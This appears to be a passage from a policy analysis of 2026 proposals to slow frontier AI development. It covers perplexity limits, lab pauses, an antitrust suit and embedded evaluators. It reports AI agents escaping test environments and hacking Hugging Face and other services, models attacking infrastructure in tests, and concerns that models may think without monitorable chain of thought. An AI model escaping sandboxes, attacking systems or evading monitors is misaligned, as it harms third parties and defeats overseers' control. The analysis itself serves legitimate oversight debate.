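The same commentator objected that Pachocki would use an automated researcher that nobody fully understands to solve the problem of not understanding AI. In a response also titled *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argued that building an automated alignment researcher looks very much like building an AI that improves itself, and he saw no sign that OpenAI was avoiding the latter. The resemblance makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI is using its time for safety or for speed.

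*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an interview with Fortune on 11 September in which Altman went further than he had before. Asked why he didn't get in a room with the heads of the rival labs and make a plan, he replied, "I think that will happen." He said a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and he doubted that the labs could push much further on capabilities without more progress on monitorability and alignment.

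The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and said it did not mean halting training. He wanted it now because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

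Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, for much the same reason as Altman. Nobody could say what to do with the time, and he compared studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered current models much better subjects, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that each lab first submit to checks by a team of outside evaluators, who would have permanent access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits with government support, which they might need to stay within antitrust law. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The order makes sense, because a lab has little reason to honour a limit if it can't tell whether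 its rivals are doing the same.

According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, since a slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking. OpenAI's support weakens that suspicion somewhat, because a company that has fallen behind has less to gain from keeping the ranking fixed, though both OpenAI and Anthropic would still gain against smaller competitors. The commentator in Huxiu made the same complaint about countries, arguing that audits and mandatory standards make today's leaders permanent and that a country still catching up would never do so if it slowed down.

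That month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman later noted that the labs had also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of this established a unit for expressing a limit on speed.

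### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model reads text in word-pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, average these over the whole text and reverse the sign to get the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. A lower log-perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

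Pachocki favors the measure because he believes that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that models gain from learning to predict text. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. He acknowledged that publishing the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training, and released the results. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

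Converting a score back into a probability shows how much that is. With natural logarithms, the usual convention for this measure, a model with a hypothetical score of 0.5 gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. After a year, the score would be 0.478 at the old rate, a probability of 62%, and 0.344 at the new rate, a probability of 71%. If the logarithms are in base 2, a score of 0.5 already means a probability of 71%. The sevenfold acceleration is the same in either base, but any agreement that sets a numerical limit has to state which base it uses.

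With such a unit, the labs could write down the yearly cap from 2023. If they agreed on a maximum fall of 0.05 a year, for example, OpenAI's progress before 2026 would have been well within the limit, but it would now have to spread a year of progress at the current rate over about three years.

A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which would miss the gains labs make as they keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. It might give some warning of when chain-of-thought monitoring will fail too, because perplexity measures progress in pretraining. Pachocki had warned in his September essay that better pretraining lets models think without writing their thoughts down, so monitors can't read them.

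Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but objected that it covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although they are almost three years apart and OpenAI taught its models to reason in between. A cap on perplexity would have allowed all the progress made in that time, including in the last four months, when OpenAI's score on its own test of professional work nearly doubled.

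Comparing labs is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 50, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.5 and 0.625. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this problem, but the labs would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's private code can't easily serve as one. Mowshowitz said OpenAI's scores may not correct for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reported that OpenAI admits its test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this.

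The hardest problem is deciding where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Perplexity is therefore better for limiting how fast models improve than for marking when they become dangerous. Anthropic prefers to test for capabilities directly, though Mowshowitz complained that it had not named a concrete alternative.

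### The November principles and Amodei's legislation

Altman and Brockman built on the measure eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The first principle they proposed was that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second was that moving past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

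The second principle is valuable because it would require a developer to show that a model is safe enough before going further. In an ordinary race, a worried outsider has to show that the model is dangerous, usually without access to it. But Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

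Speed limits and drug approvals change with the evidence but still constrain drivers and drug companies, because someone else decides them. Under OpenAI's November proposal, however, each lab could set its own threshold and judge its own safeguards. OpenAI argues for shared rules because competition punishes a careful lab, and says that pausing some work in September came at "a real competitive cost". The same competition would tempt labs to break a rule that nobody enforces, so by OpenAI's own reasoning the rules need an enforcer, which its proposal lacks.

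OpenAI could also have been more specific about the trigger. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had already said that monitoring was getting less reliable, and Altman had said that capabilities shouldn't go much further without progress on it. These statements imply that the first threshold is near. OpenAI had just published its scores, so it was in a good position to suggest a number.

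The same day, Amodei (2026) published a more concrete proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The legislature would set the limit, and outsiders inside the labs could check that companies followed it. The limit would apply to every new frontier model, so nobody would first have to agree that an emergency had begun.

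The wait limits how often AI can improve its successor. Even if training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six rounds a year. That might prevent a runaway process, but it would do little about a single very large jump.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. OpenAI had said a year earlier that AI about as capable as the systems of the time should not face a "50-state patchwork". Mowshowitz was less convinced by Amodei's belief that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards by staying ahead, since a leader that others copy also makes them develop AI faster.

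Amodei called his essay an early outline, so for now it binds rivals no more than OpenAI's principles do. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

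## Whether OpenAI has acted on what its leaders say

OpenAI twice paused training of its newest models on its own in August and September 2026. Anthropic also adopted its 14-day wait without a law or a deal with its rivals. Before these pauses, OpenAI's leaders had mostly promised to slow down later, so the pauses are the best evidence of whether they meant it.

### The training pauses and the Astra releases

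In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and its other research and product work continued.

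OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required better safeguards before work continued, so a threshold OpenAI had written down in advance changed its schedule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

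The new safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, so a fixed stock of chips can do about a sixth less of that work. A rival that doesn't monitor its models keeps that capacity, so monitoring is better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause.

It is less clear that OpenAI slowed down alone. Four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Yet two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents of its own that came to light in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two pauses probably overlapped. OpenAI still deserves some credit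 for announcing its pause while its closest rival was publicly arguing against one and Google had announced nothing similar.

The pause was also short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. In tests modelled on the July incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

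That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the tests and decided what counted as a pass. About three weeks after the large run restarted, its agents escaped from a secure environment again, and OpenAI paused training for a second time, Fortune reported on 26 September. The August safeguards were evidently not enough to prevent another escape. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the pause to growing reports of AI agents going rogue.

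OpenAI has not quantified the "real competitive cost" of the September pause, but it can't have been crippling, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The August announcement also mentioned only reinforcement learning, not pretraining, although progress in pretraining is one of Pachocki's reasons for worrying about monitoring.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of the ad hoc decisions made so far. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, but told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. If Freedman is right, competition for researchers can push a lab towards caution as well as speed.

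A harder test would come if a rival released a dangerous model while OpenAI was holding back its own. OpenAI planned for this in April 2025 by adding a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

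There is a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can get a dangerous ability from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model inconvenience its users and protect few people. But the clause lets the least careful lab influence everyone else's standards. If several labs adopted a similar clause, a single reckless release could loosen the rules at all of them. The clause also weakens OpenAI's claim that it slows down for safety, because the company has said in advance when it might stop doing so.

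OpenAI did not invoke the clause for Astra. It justified the release by citing the model's own safeguards, not a rival's actions. It is uncertain whether the clause will last, because OpenAI said in August that it was revising the framework and did not mention the clause.

### Working with rivals, and the antitrust suit

OpenAI has cooperated with its competitors for years on matters that don't affect anyone's speed. In July 2023 it founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members share safety research and information about threats, but the forum does not limit what they build or when they release it.

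The most substantial exchange before 2026 took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August, and Anthropic published its own. Each lab risked embarrassment by letting a competitor look for faults and report them. But the models were already on the market, so a bad result could not have delayed a launch.

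By 2026 employees were asking for more. Pachocki and Amodei both signed the July letter on pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan. Because the signatories asked only for tools, the companies could support the letter without giving anything up.

In September the labs moved closer to a deal of their own. Amodei had written that the government might need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver before competitors could hold certain safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

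On 18 September, three days after Lehane spoke, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They brought the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

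The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies made the deal in the open, and their evidence consists of press reports and the executives' own words:

- They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave the same day as the acceptance.
- They cite Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption, and Lehane's remark about the weeks of joint work, as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.
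- They trace the coordination back to the July letter, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The plaintiffs object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down together. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They also do not claim that the safety worries are fake.

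That distinction is central to OpenAI's case for coordination, because its leaders want the labs to slow down together, which the plaintiffs say the law forbids. A good motive may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether the companies made an agreement. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development, and he promised to match Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators, but those statements included no speed limit or date. Companies can publicly reach similar conclusions without making a deal, though Lehane's weeks of joint work make that defence harder for OpenAI. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

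Even if the companies win, the threat of triple damages gives their lawyers a reason to keep future talks vague. A US waiver would solve only part of the problem, because the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The safest legal route is a government rule that applies to every lab, which OpenAI's leaders say they want.

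The labs can still work together on narrower problems. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found and reported to the US government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, although a government request would have made a joint halt easier to justify. Either company may have cut back without saying so.

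### The outside assessors

In September, Altman called giving independent evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic, which had offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. This promise matters more than most of OpenAI's other gestures because rivals are unlikely to trust a slowdown that nobody can check.

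On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

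Some of the terms are good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details but not a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

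Critics say OpenAI's safety program is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees without prior approval can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's team unless OpenAI knows about it. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would probably hesitate.

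OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment. It said it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that the company had chosen credible groups without being forced to. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

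OpenAI's pilots can fairly be judged against recommendations that the research organisation GovAI published in September, before OpenAI announced its terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pilots, of six weeks and four months, fall short of that, though OpenAI calls them a first phase and they could lead to a permanent arrangement.

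The assessors are studying whether OpenAI's models are aligned and whether its monitoring works. Their assignments don't include measuring how fast the company is advancing, so Anthropic could not rely on them to learn whether OpenAI was keeping to a pacing deal.

### Whether the promises bind

Altman's pledge on access was not legally binding, and OpenAI decided for itself what would satisfy it. In October the company fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the July incident. After the November announcement, he called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". His firing may have biased him against the company, but the published terms support his main point.

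Critics also compare the leaders' calls for regulation with OpenAI's lobbying. In 2023 TIME obtained documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when an actual bill was proposed.

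OpenAI answered that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, because a different law in each state would be hard to follow and would slow American companies down. Altman repeated part of this in September 2026, when he welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" (quoted in ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The position is coherent, and many companies outside AI share it, but it doesn't explain why Altman turned against federal licensing between 2023 and 2025.

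Brockman's political spending has drawn similar criticism. He is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from him, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. The group favours a single national policy on AI over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

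The money is Brockman's, not OpenAI's, and a person can sincerely want strong federal rules while opposing state ones. But Brockman also signed the November principles, which put the burden of showing safety on developers. A law like Bores's is a modest step in that direction, yet he was funding a campaign against its sponsor.

State laws can turn a company's promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework some legal weight, although the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. If Congress granted the relief from state AI laws that OpenAI requested in March 2025, without writing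 a similar duty into federal law, OpenAI would no longer be legally required to follow its framework.
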